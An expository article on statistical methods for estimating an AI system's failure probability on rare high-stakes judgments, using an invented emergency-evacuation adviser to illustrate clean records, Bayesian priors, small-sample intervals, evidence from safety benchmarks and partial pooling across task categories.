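# Estimating AI reliability on rare high-stakes judgments from very few observations

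## What does it mean to estimate an AI system's reliability on rare judgments?

A system's reliability is the probability that it works without failure for a stated amount of use under stated conditions. Engineers have estimated the reliability of telephone switches, aircraft controls and nuclear plants for decades. Researchers now apply the same statistical methods to AI systems, especially large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. The basic procedure is to run the system many times on the kind of work it will do and divide the number of failures by the number of runs.

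Estimating an error rate by dividing errors by total cases requires a long record, and some judgments never produce one. A *high-stakes judgment* is a decision or recommendation whose error would be catastrophic or irreversible, such as whether to evacuate a city. Most cities rarely face that choice, so an AI system that advises on it may have only eight or ten scored cases, quite possibly all correct. A set of scored judgments with no failures is a *clean record*, and the difficulty is working out how much evidence of reliability a short one provides.

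### Scarce occasions and scarce failures

Failure data can be scarce because there are hardly any judgments to score, or because there are millions of judgments and almost none go wrong.

Serious failures are rare in driverless taxis. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, reports 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025, with about 0.02 crashes per million miles that caused a serious injury or death, or about three crashes in total. (Quartz (2026) reported that the distance had passed 220 million miles by March 2026.) Three crashes is a small sample, but over 170.7 million miles it is enough to put the rate well below Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, 0.22 per million.

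Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Evaluators typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million queries. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 99.9% chance of finding no dangerous answers, yet a billion queries a day will produce about a thousand of them daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) says more generally that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent in deployment. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that sampling outputs until a failure turns up takes an impractical amount of computing when the failure probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Still, the limit is largely one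 of computing, since testers can always generate more queries or choose them more cleverly.

A shortage of real cases is hard to make up for with invented ones. A tester can ask an AI system about a million imaginary floods, but somebody has to know the right answer to each. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) describes this problem in a more routine task, the sorting of insurance claims by language models. No key of correct choices existed. Building one would have meant asking experts, which is expensive, and the key would have depended on which experts were asked. Waiting for the outcome doesn't settle which choice was right either, because luck also affects outcomes. If a city evacuates ahead of a hurricane that then veers out to sea, the advice to leave may still have been sound.

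Simulation can sometimes provide many test cases for situations that rarely occur. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, which it seldom has to do in real life. The utility owned a simulator that could produce emergencies statistically representative of real ones, and the parties accepted that they could tell correctly, each time, whether the software had done its job. Testers could therefore run thousands of trials. It would be much harder to build a simulator of that quality for a city in a flood and to agree on the right answer for every run.

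### What the probability refers to

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that different systems need different measures of reliability. A rate of failures over time suits a system that continuously controls something dangerous. For a system that acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, the natural measure is the probability that it fails when called on. An AI that advises on evacuations is much more like the shutdown system, so it makes sense to measure its probability of failure per judgment.

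The *failure probability* $p$ is the chance that the system errs on one judgment drawn at random from a specified task category. A *task category* is a group of judgments that the analyst treats as sharing one failure probability. Treating them this way is an assumption, because judgments in the same category still differ, as any two evacuation decisions do.

Anyone who means to rely on the system more than once will also want to know how it will fare over a run of judgments. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, which introduces a model called HIP-LLM, define reliability as the probability that all of the next $n$ tasks succeed. If $p$ were known, and one judgment had no influence on the next, this would be

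$$R(n) = (1-p)^n.$$

If the failure probability $p$ is 2%, a single judgment is correct 98% of the time. Ten in a row are all correct 82% of the time, and fifty in a row only 36%. Littlewood and Wright argue that the user of a critical system needs this kind of prediction. Someone can be highly confident that $p$ lies below some limit and still not know how likely the system is to get through the year without a failure.

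$R(n)$ is easy to confuse with pass^k, a common measure in tests of AI agents, which is the probability that $k$ attempts at *the same task* all succeed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives a toy example in which an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, or 35% on average. The agent gets two fresh tasks both right about 12% of the time ($0.35^2$). If it attempts one task twice, the average chance of two successes is 19%, because an easy task is still easy on the second attempt. Asking an adviser about one flood eight times therefore mostly measures how consistent the adviser is about that flood, and does not count as eight cases.

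### The failure rule and the operational profile

These probabilities are meaningful only once someone has defined what counts as a failure and what mix of tasks the system will face. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) lists both among the things testers must specify before they can measure reliability.

For ordinary software, failure is fairly easy to define: the program fails when its output departs from the written requirements. Language models have no such requirements, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat reliability as conditional on a stated definition of failure and a stated scoring process, not as a property of the model alone. For evacuation decisions, the definition has to cover whether advice to leave counts as correct if it comes six hours late or sends people out by a road that later floods. Whoever scores the cases has to settle such questions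 beforehand, because a scorer who decides case by case, knowing how each one ended, can make almost any record look clean.

A single failure probability $p$ also counts all failures equally, so evacuating a city unnecessarily weighs the same as leaving people in the path of a flood. Musa and Ackerman handled this by sorting failures into classes of severity, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues distinguish reliability from safety for much the same reason. A reliable system can be unsafe if some of its rare failures are catastrophic, and an unreliable one can be safe if its frequent failures hurt nobody.

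The *operational profile* is the relative frequency with which each kind of task occurs in actual use. In the reactor case, the testers first listed types of emergency, such as a broken pipe with loss of coolant, and gave each type a probability. They then assigned probabilities to the details within each type, such as the size and position of the break. The profile matters because the same product can be reliable for one user and not for another. Littlewood and Strigini observe that operating systems, for example, differ greatly in reliability from one site to the next.

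### An invented example

Suppose an AI adviser works for a regional emergency centre. A panel of experienced emergency managers has marked each of its recommendations right or wrong, using only the information the adviser had at the time. Categories A to E cover routine matters, such as where to send ambulances, and category F covers whether to evacuate a city. The figures are invented.

| Category | Judgments scored | Failures | Observed failure rate |
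|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 4 | 1.0% |
| B | 200 | 17 | 8.5% |
| C | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |
| D | 100 | 6 | 6.0% |
| E | 100 | 2 | 2.0% |
| F (evacuate a city) | 8 | 0 | 0% |

Across the five routine categories, the adviser failed 34 times in 1,000, or 3.4%. That figure depends on how often each category comes up. If the observed rates for each category are accurate, the same adviser would fail 4.0% of the time at a centre that used it equally often for all five, and 5.7% of the time at a centre where half the questions fell in category B and the rest were spread evenly over the other four.

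If the profile also includes evacuations, at one judgment in a thousand, getting every one of them wrong would raise the adviser's overall failure rate only from 3.4% to 3.5%. An average weighted by use is the right summary for many purposes, but it barely reflects errors in the category where they would do the most harm, so F has to be estimated separately.

### From a record to an estimate

Bayesian statistics represents beliefs about the unknown failure probability $p$ as a probability distribution. This distribution is called the *prior* before the analyst considers the data and the *posterior* afterwards. To compute the posterior from the prior, the analyst needs to know how probable the observed record would be for each possible value of $p$.

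If the judgments are independent and share the same $p$, the probability of seeing $r$ failures in $m$ judgments is the binomial likelihood:

$$P(r \mid p) = \binom{m}{r}\, p^{r} (1-p)^{m-r}.$$

Independence is an idealisation. Littlewood and Wright thought it reasonable for the reactor, where emergencies are far apart in time and the system keeps no memory between them. For language models, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume it only for tasks that each start in a fresh session. The assumption fails for an agent that carries memory or unfinished work from one task to the next.

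For the prior, the usual choice is a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Beta($a$, $b$) has a density proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$ and a mean of $a/(a+b)$. Its attraction is that it has the same algebraic form as the likelihood. Multiply the two and the exponents simply add, which leaves another Beta distribution:

$$\text{Beta}(a,\,b) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{Beta}(a + \text{failures},\; b + \text{successes}).$$

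For category E, someone with no idea of the adviser's quality might start from the flat prior Beta(1, 1), under which every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After 2 failures and 98 successes, the posterior is Beta(3, 99), with a mean of 3/102, or 2.9%. This is above the observed 2% because the flat prior has a mean of 50%, which raises the estimate slightly.

How hard a prior pulls depends on the sum $a + b$. This is the *prior strength*, written ν, and it works as a number of imaginary observations. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate, with weights ν and $m$. In category E the flat prior has the weight of 2 observations against 100 real ones. (Conventions vary a little. Botts (2024), in *Bayesian Statistics*, a primer for reliability engineers, gives a formula in which the flat prior counts as zero observations.)

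The same posterior yields the reliability over future judgments. It is the average of $(1-p)^n$ over the whole distribution, and for a Beta posterior there is an exact formula. The chance that the adviser gets its next 50 judgments in category E all right comes to

$$\frac{99 \times 100 \times 101}{149 \times 150 \times 151} \approx 30\%.$$

Treating the observed 2% as the true value gave 36%. The posterior gives a lower figure because it puts about two thirds of its weight on failure probabilities above 2%, which could easily have produced the same record.

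All this requires choosing $a$ and $b$, and reliability engineers have no settled way of doing so. Botts collects three quite different priors from published reliability studies. None of them concerns AI advisers, but they can show how the choice of prior affects the results. The table restates them in terms of failures and applies each, along with the flat prior, to categories E and F.

| Prior | Strength ν | Prior mean | Estimate for E | Estimate for F |
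|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 50% | 2.9% | 10% |
| Beta(1, 3) | 4 | 25% | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| Beta(0.8, 7.2) | 8 | 10% | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| Beta(0.5, 27.3) | 27.8 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

The choice of prior hardly matters with a hundred judgments, but with eight, the highest estimate is about seven times the lowest, and the eight evacuations provide little evidence about which prior was sensible.

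Leaving out the prior does not help. The observed failure rate in F is zero, and the textbook formula for its standard error also gives zero, as if eight correct answers had proved the adviser infallible. Milletarì and Kundu warn against reading an unbroken run of successes this way. The emergency centre could instead use the adviser's much longer record in other categories, but failure rates there range from 1% in category A to 8.5% in category B, and it is not obvious that evacuating a city resembles either of them. What can the centre justifiably say about the adviser's chance of being wrong on the ninth evacuation?

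## How much can a handful of direct observations show?

Eight correct evacuation recommendations rule out a very bad adviser, but little else. If the adviser's failure probability $p$ on evacuations were 50%, it would have only a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight right. If $p$ were 10%, it would have a 43% chance, so this record can't distinguish a mediocre adviser from a nearly perfect one.

Statisticians usually draw the line at the value of $p$ for which a clean record would have a 5% chance. With $n$ judgments and no failures,

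$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 8$ this gives 31%, so on this evidence alone the centre can say with 95% confidence that the adviser gets at most about three evacuations in ten wrong.

The 95% means that, whatever the true $p$, the method sets the bound below it for at most 5% of records. Calculating the probability that this particular adviser's $p$ is below 31% requires a prior. A flat prior, Beta(1, 1), gives the posterior Beta(1, 9), under which $p$ has a 95% probability of being below 28%. The same posterior gives only a 9/17 chance, or 53%, that the next eight recommendations are all correct. Under a flat prior, a clean run generally gives only slightly better than even odds of another clean run of the same length.

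For larger $n$, the bound is close to $3/n$, because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is too high for eight judgments (37.5%) but nearly exact for a hundred (3.0%, against 2.95%). The table gives the exact number of judgments needed to reach a given bound if none goes wrong, and the number needed if one does.

| 95% upper bound on $p$ | Judgments, no failures | Judgments, one failure |
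|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 |

A region that faced one evacuation decision a year would need about 300 years of correct advice to bring the bound on the error rate down to 1%. Even then, the bound would cover only decisions like those the panel had scored. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

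### Error bars on small samples

Most published error bars on AI tests rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows roughly a normal curve. The 95% interval is then the observed rate $\hat p$ plus or minus

$$1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

Besides shrinking to nothing on a clean record like F's, such an interval can include impossible values: for category E it starts below zero.

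Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the truth. They drew 100 values of a model's true accuracy, uniformly between 0 and 1. For each value, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and computed intervals by several methods. A 95% interval should contain the true accuracy 95% of the time, but even with 100 questions, intervals from the central limit theorem did so only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers thousands of times to see how much the average varies, also contained it less than 95% of the time. The bootstrap cannot show any uncertainty when every observed answer is correct, because resampling eight correct answers always produces eight correct answers.

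Those results average over all possible accuracies, and the problem is far worse for a system that seldom fails. Suppose the adviser's true failure probability on evacuations were 3.4%, the same as its overall rate on routine matters. It would have no failures in eight cases 76% of the time, and the "95%" interval would then run from 0 to 0. The interval would therefore contain the true value about 24% of the time.

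Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval as a replacement. The Wilson interval still uses the normal curve, but it calculates the spread separately for each candidate value of $p$, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when the sample contains no failures. The Bayesian interval comes from the posterior under a flat prior. A third method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, extends the exact calculation above to records that contain failures and guarantees at least 95% coverage. Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary, but the guarantee seems worth some extra width when deciding whether to evacuate a city.

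| Method (95%, two-sided) | E: 2 failures in 100 | F: 0 failures in 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0% to 32.4% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.3% to 33.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.2% to 7.0% | 0% to 36.9% |

(The Clopper–Pearson limit for F is above 31% because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, while the one-sided bound allows all 5% at the top.)

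The simulation somewhat favors the Bayesian method because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same flat distribution that the method uses as its prior, which guarantees correct coverage on average. When they drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than those from the central limit theorem. But the Bayesian interval for F excludes every failure probability below 0.3%, even though eight correct answers are no evidence against a failure probability that low. A one-sided upper bound makes more sense for safety purposes.

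### A real test of judgment with 92 cases

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, a model has to say which one experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimate for human researchers is 77%.

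The Wilson interval for 60% of 92 runs is 49.8% to 69.4%, which just includes the 50% expected from guessing. The interval for the human figure, which Baig and colleagues checked on 85 pairs, is 67% to 85%. The gap between the best model and the researchers is therefore probably real, but the test provides little evidence about how the models rank against each other. Baig and colleagues put the uncertainty at roughly ten points either way for each model, and almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance.

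Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the 92 pairs come from only 50 proposals, and some appear in as many as ten pairs. A model that misreads one proposal can get several pairs wrong. If the 92 pairs carried only as much information as 50 independent ones, the interval for Fable 5 would widen to 46–72%.

Adding more pairs would take a lot of expert time. Baig and colleagues gave each of 45 research questions to four researchers, who spent 90 minutes rating the proposals for every five questions and another hour discussing them with a partner. That comes to about 90 hours of work for 92 usable pairs.

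### How far a clean record should move the odds

A clean record can also serve to compare two specific hypotheses about the failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does this for safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful output. Under one hypothesis the model produces harmful output at an elevated rate $p_u$. Under the other, the rate is an acceptable $r p_u$, where $r$ is typically one half. A clean result on $n$ prompts multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by the likelihood ratio

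$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-r p_u}\right)^{n}.$$

A ratio of 1 is no evidence, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety. Kaur's main example uses 520 requests, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result lowers the probability that the model has the higher rate from a prior of 50% to 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%.

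There is thus a limit to how much a test of a given size can show even if everything goes well. Kaur calls it the evidential ceiling. Suppose the evaluator wants the odds to shrink at least to a fraction $\tau$ of what they were, and can afford at most $N$ prompts. A clean result can do this only if the rate in question is above

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N(1-r)}.$$

Halving the odds ($\tau = r = 0.5$) with 520 prompts requires an elevated rate of at least 0.27%. With 100,000 prompts, Kaur's illustrative limit on what is feasible, the minimum rate is about one in 72,000.

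A single failure in the same test would give a ratio of $\Lambda_1 = \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-rp_u}\right)^{n-1}$. Kaur measures the strength of evidence by the logarithm of the ratio and finds that a clean record and a single failure are equally strong at

$$p^{\times} \approx \frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)},$$

or 0.133% for 520 prompts. Below that rate one failure outweighs a clean record, by a factor of 1.7 at 0.1% and almost 26 at 0.01%. Above it the clean record is stronger, by a factor of 1.4 at 1%. The comparison at 1% is a little odd, however. A model with a 1% failure rate would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one with a 0.5% rate two or three times, so a single failure also favours the safer hypothesis. It counts against the model only if the elevated rate is below about 0.27%.

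Suppose the evacuation adviser's failure rate is either 4% or 2%, with even odds. Eight correct recommendations give a likelihood ratio of 0.85, which lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 46%. One failure among the eight would have given a ratio of 1.73 and raised the probability to 63%. With $n = 8$, the two results shift the odds equally when the higher rate is about 9% and the lower rate is half that. Any failure rate a city would plausibly accept is below 9%, so the centre would learn more from one bad recommendation among eight than from eight good ones.

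Kaur sets the threshold $\tau$ according to the stakes. If trusting a bad system is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a good one, and the odds start out even, then $\tau$ is 0.01. Reaching that threshold with hypothesized error rates of 4% and 2% would take 224 clean evacuations.

These numbers depend on which two hypotheses the analyst picks. The same eight recommendations cut the odds by a factor of 16 when the analyst tests 30% against 1%, but only by a factor of 1.2 when the analyst tests 4% against 2%. Spreading a prior over all values of $p$ avoids picking a pair, but the analyst must then defend the prior.

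The choice of test cases matters too. Kaur considers a test that an unsafe model fails 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. Passing it once cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine, far more than eight ordinary evacuations do. The centre might therefore learn more from one revealing scenario than from a decade of real decisions. But somebody would first have to try the scenario on advisers of known quality to find out how revealing it is. Kaur observes that laboratories almost never report the equivalent figure for their own tests.

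### What counts as a separate observation

All these calculations assume independent trials. Prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, and so may recommendations made during the same storm. The standard correction divides the number of observations by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the average number of observations in a cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. Suppose the eight evacuation decisions came from two storms, four from each, with a correlation of 0.5. They would then be worth about three independent decisions, and three clean decisions only bound the failure probability at 63%. (Kaur treats the correction as an approximation and prefers a model that represents the clusters explicitly.)

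Published results don't always make clear what counts as a trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The exact interval for that rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't report how many of those were harmful. A reader can therefore estimate what share of prompts are risky, but not how often a user will receive a harmful answer.

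Repeating a prompt a few times shows little about how often a model fails on it. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran four language models on about 225 safety and security prompts. With three samples per prompt, at the setting that makes output least random, 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs showed no failure. But a model that fails on a prompt 5% of the time will still pass three times in a row 86% of the time.

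Broadwater then drew 100 samples per prompt at the same setting. Failures appeared on prompts that had looked safe, and for most prompts the estimates settled only after about 20 to 50 samples. Models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two in failure probability. The share of failures in three samples is correct on average, so the sample size alone doesn't support Broadwater's conclusion that shallow testing underestimates the overall failure rate. The main weakness of drawing only three samples is that it can miss prompts that fail occasionally.

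The emergency centre could use this method by rerunning the adviser on the eight past floods. This adds no new cases, but it takes little effort, and the panel has already worked out what good advice would have been. If the adviser gave bad advice in a fifth of the reruns of one flood, its clean record would be partly due to luck.

### Comparing two rare failure rates

The centre may only want to know whether the adviser errs less often than its own managers do. Even that comparison takes a lot of data. Suppose the adviser's failure probability is 2% and the managers' is 4%, and each has handled eight evacuations. There is a 61% chance that both have clean records, which would give the centre no evidence about who is better.

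Fudenberg, He and Imhof (2017), in *Bayesian posteriors for arbitrarily rare events*, work out how much data such a comparison needs. Their example is a doctor choosing between a routine operation and a new drug, either of which can in rare cases cause a life-threatening complication. They prove that a Bayesian doctor will very probably get the comparison right, to within a chosen margin, once the *expected number* of complications from the riskier treatment exceeds a constant, provided a reasonable share of the data comes from the other treatment. The constant depends on the prior and the accuracy the doctor wants, but not on how rare the complications are. The best earlier result required the expected number to grow without limit as the events became rarer.

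An ordinary sample-size calculation shows the same pattern. Kaur finds that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per model, on which the worse model would fail about 37 times. The same formula gives about 900 evacuations each for 4% against 2%, and about 37,000 for 0.1% against 0.05%. The worse performer would again fail about 36 or 37 times in each case. Detecting a twofold difference in failure rates therefore takes a few dozen failures, and more observations are needed to see that many when failures are rarer.

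The theorem's one condition on the prior is that its density must not vanish too quickly as $p$ approaches zero. Every Beta prior meets this condition. Fudenberg and colleagues give a counterexample, a prior proportional to $e^{-1/p}$, which nearly rules out tiny probabilities in advance. With this prior, the data required grow with the square of $1/p$, so an analyst who starts out nearly certain that no system is that reliable will need a huge number of observations to accept one that is.

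### The limits of testing

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. A common requirement for critical equipment in airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to demonstrate roughly this level of reliability by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours. The average wait for the first failure would be more than a million years with one copy running, and 114 years with ten thousand copies running in parallel.

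Another approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one of them, removing six bugs cut the failure probability per input from 98% to 0.08%. If the trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini describe the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. By the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the system's estimated mean time to failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Testers find and fix the bugs that cause frequent failures early, leaving the ones that rarely cause failures. A fix can also introduce a new bug, so a good record before the fix doesn't guarantee good performance after it. Likewise, the adviser's eight correct recommendations wouldn't guarantee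 good performance if its developer replaced the underlying language model.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs in real life and so have few chances to fail. If testers can run such a system much faster than real time, they may be able to show very high reliability. For a system with one input a month and tests that take a tenth of a second, demonstrating the one-in-a-billion standard would take 16 days. But Butler and Finelli add that testers must also determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program. If a panel of emergency managers needed an hour to judge each of the adviser's answers, the 16 days would become nearly 1,600 years, and the exception would not help.

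In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument after two decades and found its basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but there was still doubt about whether the simulation was faithful and whether testers could trust the program that marked the answers. They also explained that what an assessor can show depends on the system and the evidence available about it, so applying one limit to all systems would be absurd. Other writers had commonly misread them as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, beyond which nobody could demonstrate reliability. They said that if they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident an assessor can be in a claim and in the assumptions behind it.

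They had also argued in 1993 that combining different kinds of evidence supports stronger claims than testing alone, though not strong enough for the most demanding applications. The emergency centre doesn't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion, and it has 1,000 scored judgments on routine matters in addition to its eight evacuations.

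## How can results on related tasks sharpen the estimate?

The emergency centre could ignore its 1,000 routine judgments when it rates the adviser on evacuations. Statisticians call this no pooling, and it leaves the upper bound at 31%. Complete pooling treats all the judgments as one category, with 34 failures in 1,008, or 3.4%. But failure rates in the routine categories range from 1% to 8.5%, and chance alone can't explain that much variation.

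*Partial pooling*, or *shrinkage*, moves each category's estimate toward the common mean, and moves it further when the category has few observations. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on when to stop sampling in tests of language models, recommends it for combining results from questions of unequal difficulty, particularly when some questions have many more samples than others.

### Why shrinking several estimates lowers the total error

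Suppose there are $N$ unknown quantities $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$ and one measurement $z_i$ of each, with independent normal errors of variance 1. The obvious estimate of $\theta_i$ is $z_i$. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, showed that with three or more quantities this is not the best available. James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961), then gave a simple formula that improves on it:

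$$\hat\theta_i = \left(1 - \frac{N-2}{S}\right) z_i, \qquad S = \sum_i z_i^2.$$

They proved that for $N \ge 3$ this estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the raw measurements, whatever the true values are and even if the quantities are unrelated.

To see why this is possible, multiply every measurement by the same factor $c$. The expected total squared error becomes

$$c^2 N + (1-c)^2 \sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

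The first term comes from noise and the second from bias. Lowering $c$ slightly from 1 reduces the noise term roughly in proportion to the change, while the bias term grows only with its square, so a little shrinkage always helps. The best factor is $1 - N/(N + \sum\theta_i^2)$. It depends on the unknown true values, but the expected value of $S$ is $N + \sum\theta_i^2$, so $S$ can be used to estimate roughly how much to shrink. With only one or two measurements, $S$ is too erratic for this, and no estimator beats the raw measurements for all possible true values.

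The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives the estimator's exact expected error as $N - (N-2)^2\,E[1/S]$, which is always below $N$, the expected error of the raw measurements. The estimator helps most when the true values are close to the point it shrinks the measurements toward. If the true values are all zero, the expected error is 2, however many quantities there are. When the true values are widely scattered, $S$ is large and the estimator barely changes the measurements.

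James and Stein showed that a similar improvement is possible when the penalty grows more slowly than squared error, although some people had suspected that the result depended on squared error's unlimited penalty for large misses. They also stated a version that doesn't require normal errors. The estimator can shrink toward the average of the measurements instead of zero, in which case $N-3$ replaces $N-2$ and the theorem needs at least four quantities.

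Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried this on 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. They predicted each player's batting average (hits divided by attempts) for the rest of the season. The early averages ranged from .156 to .400, but the averages for the rest of the season ranged only from .200 to .346, because much of the early spread was luck.

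The James–Stein method moved each early average about 79% of the way toward the group's mean. On a scale that gives every average about the same sampling variance, its total squared error was 5.01, against 17.56 for the unadjusted averages. The statistician John Tukey had predicted that it would reduce error by no more than 10% in practical problems. The adjusted estimate was closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players. One exception was Roberto Clemente, an outstanding hitter whom Efron and Morris had included as a hard case. The method lowered his average from .400 to .290, and he then hit .346.

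The theorem guarantees a lower *total* error, but the emergency centre cares mainly about one category. In *Shrink Responsibly*, Hull and Kolesár (2026) recommend shrinkage for decisions about many teachers or schools at once, but say an analyst who wants the effect of one particular teacher doesn't need it. In *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*, Hoff and Tokdar (2025) similarly note that a shrinkage interval can have the right coverage on average across groups but much lower coverage for a group far from the others.

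The James–Stein theorem is therefore not enough to justify shrinking the estimate for F. The centre also needs to believe that F's failure probability comes from the same distribution as those of A to E, which the calculations below assume.

### Learning the prior from other cases

If the centre knew that common distribution, it could use it as the prior for F and apply Bayes' rule. Robbins, in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956), considered the case where the distribution exists but is unknown, and an analyst faces the same estimation problem many times with a new unknown quantity each time. He found that the observations alone can be enough to approximate the Bayes estimate, and named the approach *empirical Bayes*.

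The simplest case involves counts of rare events that follow a Poisson distribution. If $P(x)$ is the proportion of all cases with exactly $x$ events, the Bayes estimate of the expected number of events for a case with $x$ of them is

$$(x+1)\,\frac{P(x+1)}{P(x)}.$$

The analyst only has to count cases, because the unknown prior no longer appears in the formula. It drops out because the Poisson probability of $x$ events multiplied by the expected number equals $x+1$ times the probability of $x+1$ events.

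Suppose an evaluator had eight judgments from each of several hundred task categories, and 600 categories had no failures while 60 had exactly one. The estimate for each category with no failures would be $60/600 = 0.1$ failures per eight judgments, or about 1.3% per judgment. The evaluator gets an estimate above zero without having to choose a prior.

Robbins gave a similar formula for binomial data, but counting cases this way requires a great many of them. With five categories of different sizes, the centre has to assume a shape for the prior and estimate only its mean and spread, which takes far fewer cases. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) applied the method to experiments comparing several versions of an online product. Empirical Bayes was more accurate than the raw averages with as few as three versions, and achieved nearly its full benefit with about ten.

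### How much weight a category's own record gets

The algebra is simplest when everything is normal. Suppose the true rates $\theta_i$ vary around a common mean $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$, and the observed rate $y_i$ varies around $\theta_i$ with sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of $\theta_i$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(y_i-\theta_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} - \frac{(\theta_i-\mu)^2}{2\tau^2}\right).$$

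Completing the square in $\theta_i$ gives another normal distribution, with mean

$$w_i\,y_i + (1-w_i)\,\mu, \qquad w_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}.$$

The weight $w_i$ on a category's own record is the share of total variance that comes from real differences between categories. If the sampling variances are equal, the James–Stein formula is the same estimate with $1-w$ calculated from the data.

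When sampling variances differ, shrinkage moves the noisiest results furthest. Efron and Morris also analysed infection rates for the parasite toxoplasma in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest apparent rate was 29% above the rate predicted from its age distribution, with a standard error of 30 percentage points, and shrinkage reduced the estimate to 3.5% above. The next city was 21% above, with a standard error of 4 points, and shrinkage reduced its estimate only to 19%.

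For failures and successes, the Beta distribution replaces the normal. It helps to write the prior as Beta($\mu\nu$, $(1-\mu)\nu$), where $\mu$ is its mean and $\nu$ is the prior strength. (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use the same form in HIP-LLM.) After $n$ judgments, the posterior mean is, as before, the average of the observed rate and $\mu$ with weights $n$ and $\nu$, so the share of a category's own record is

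$$w = \frac{n}{n+\nu}.$$

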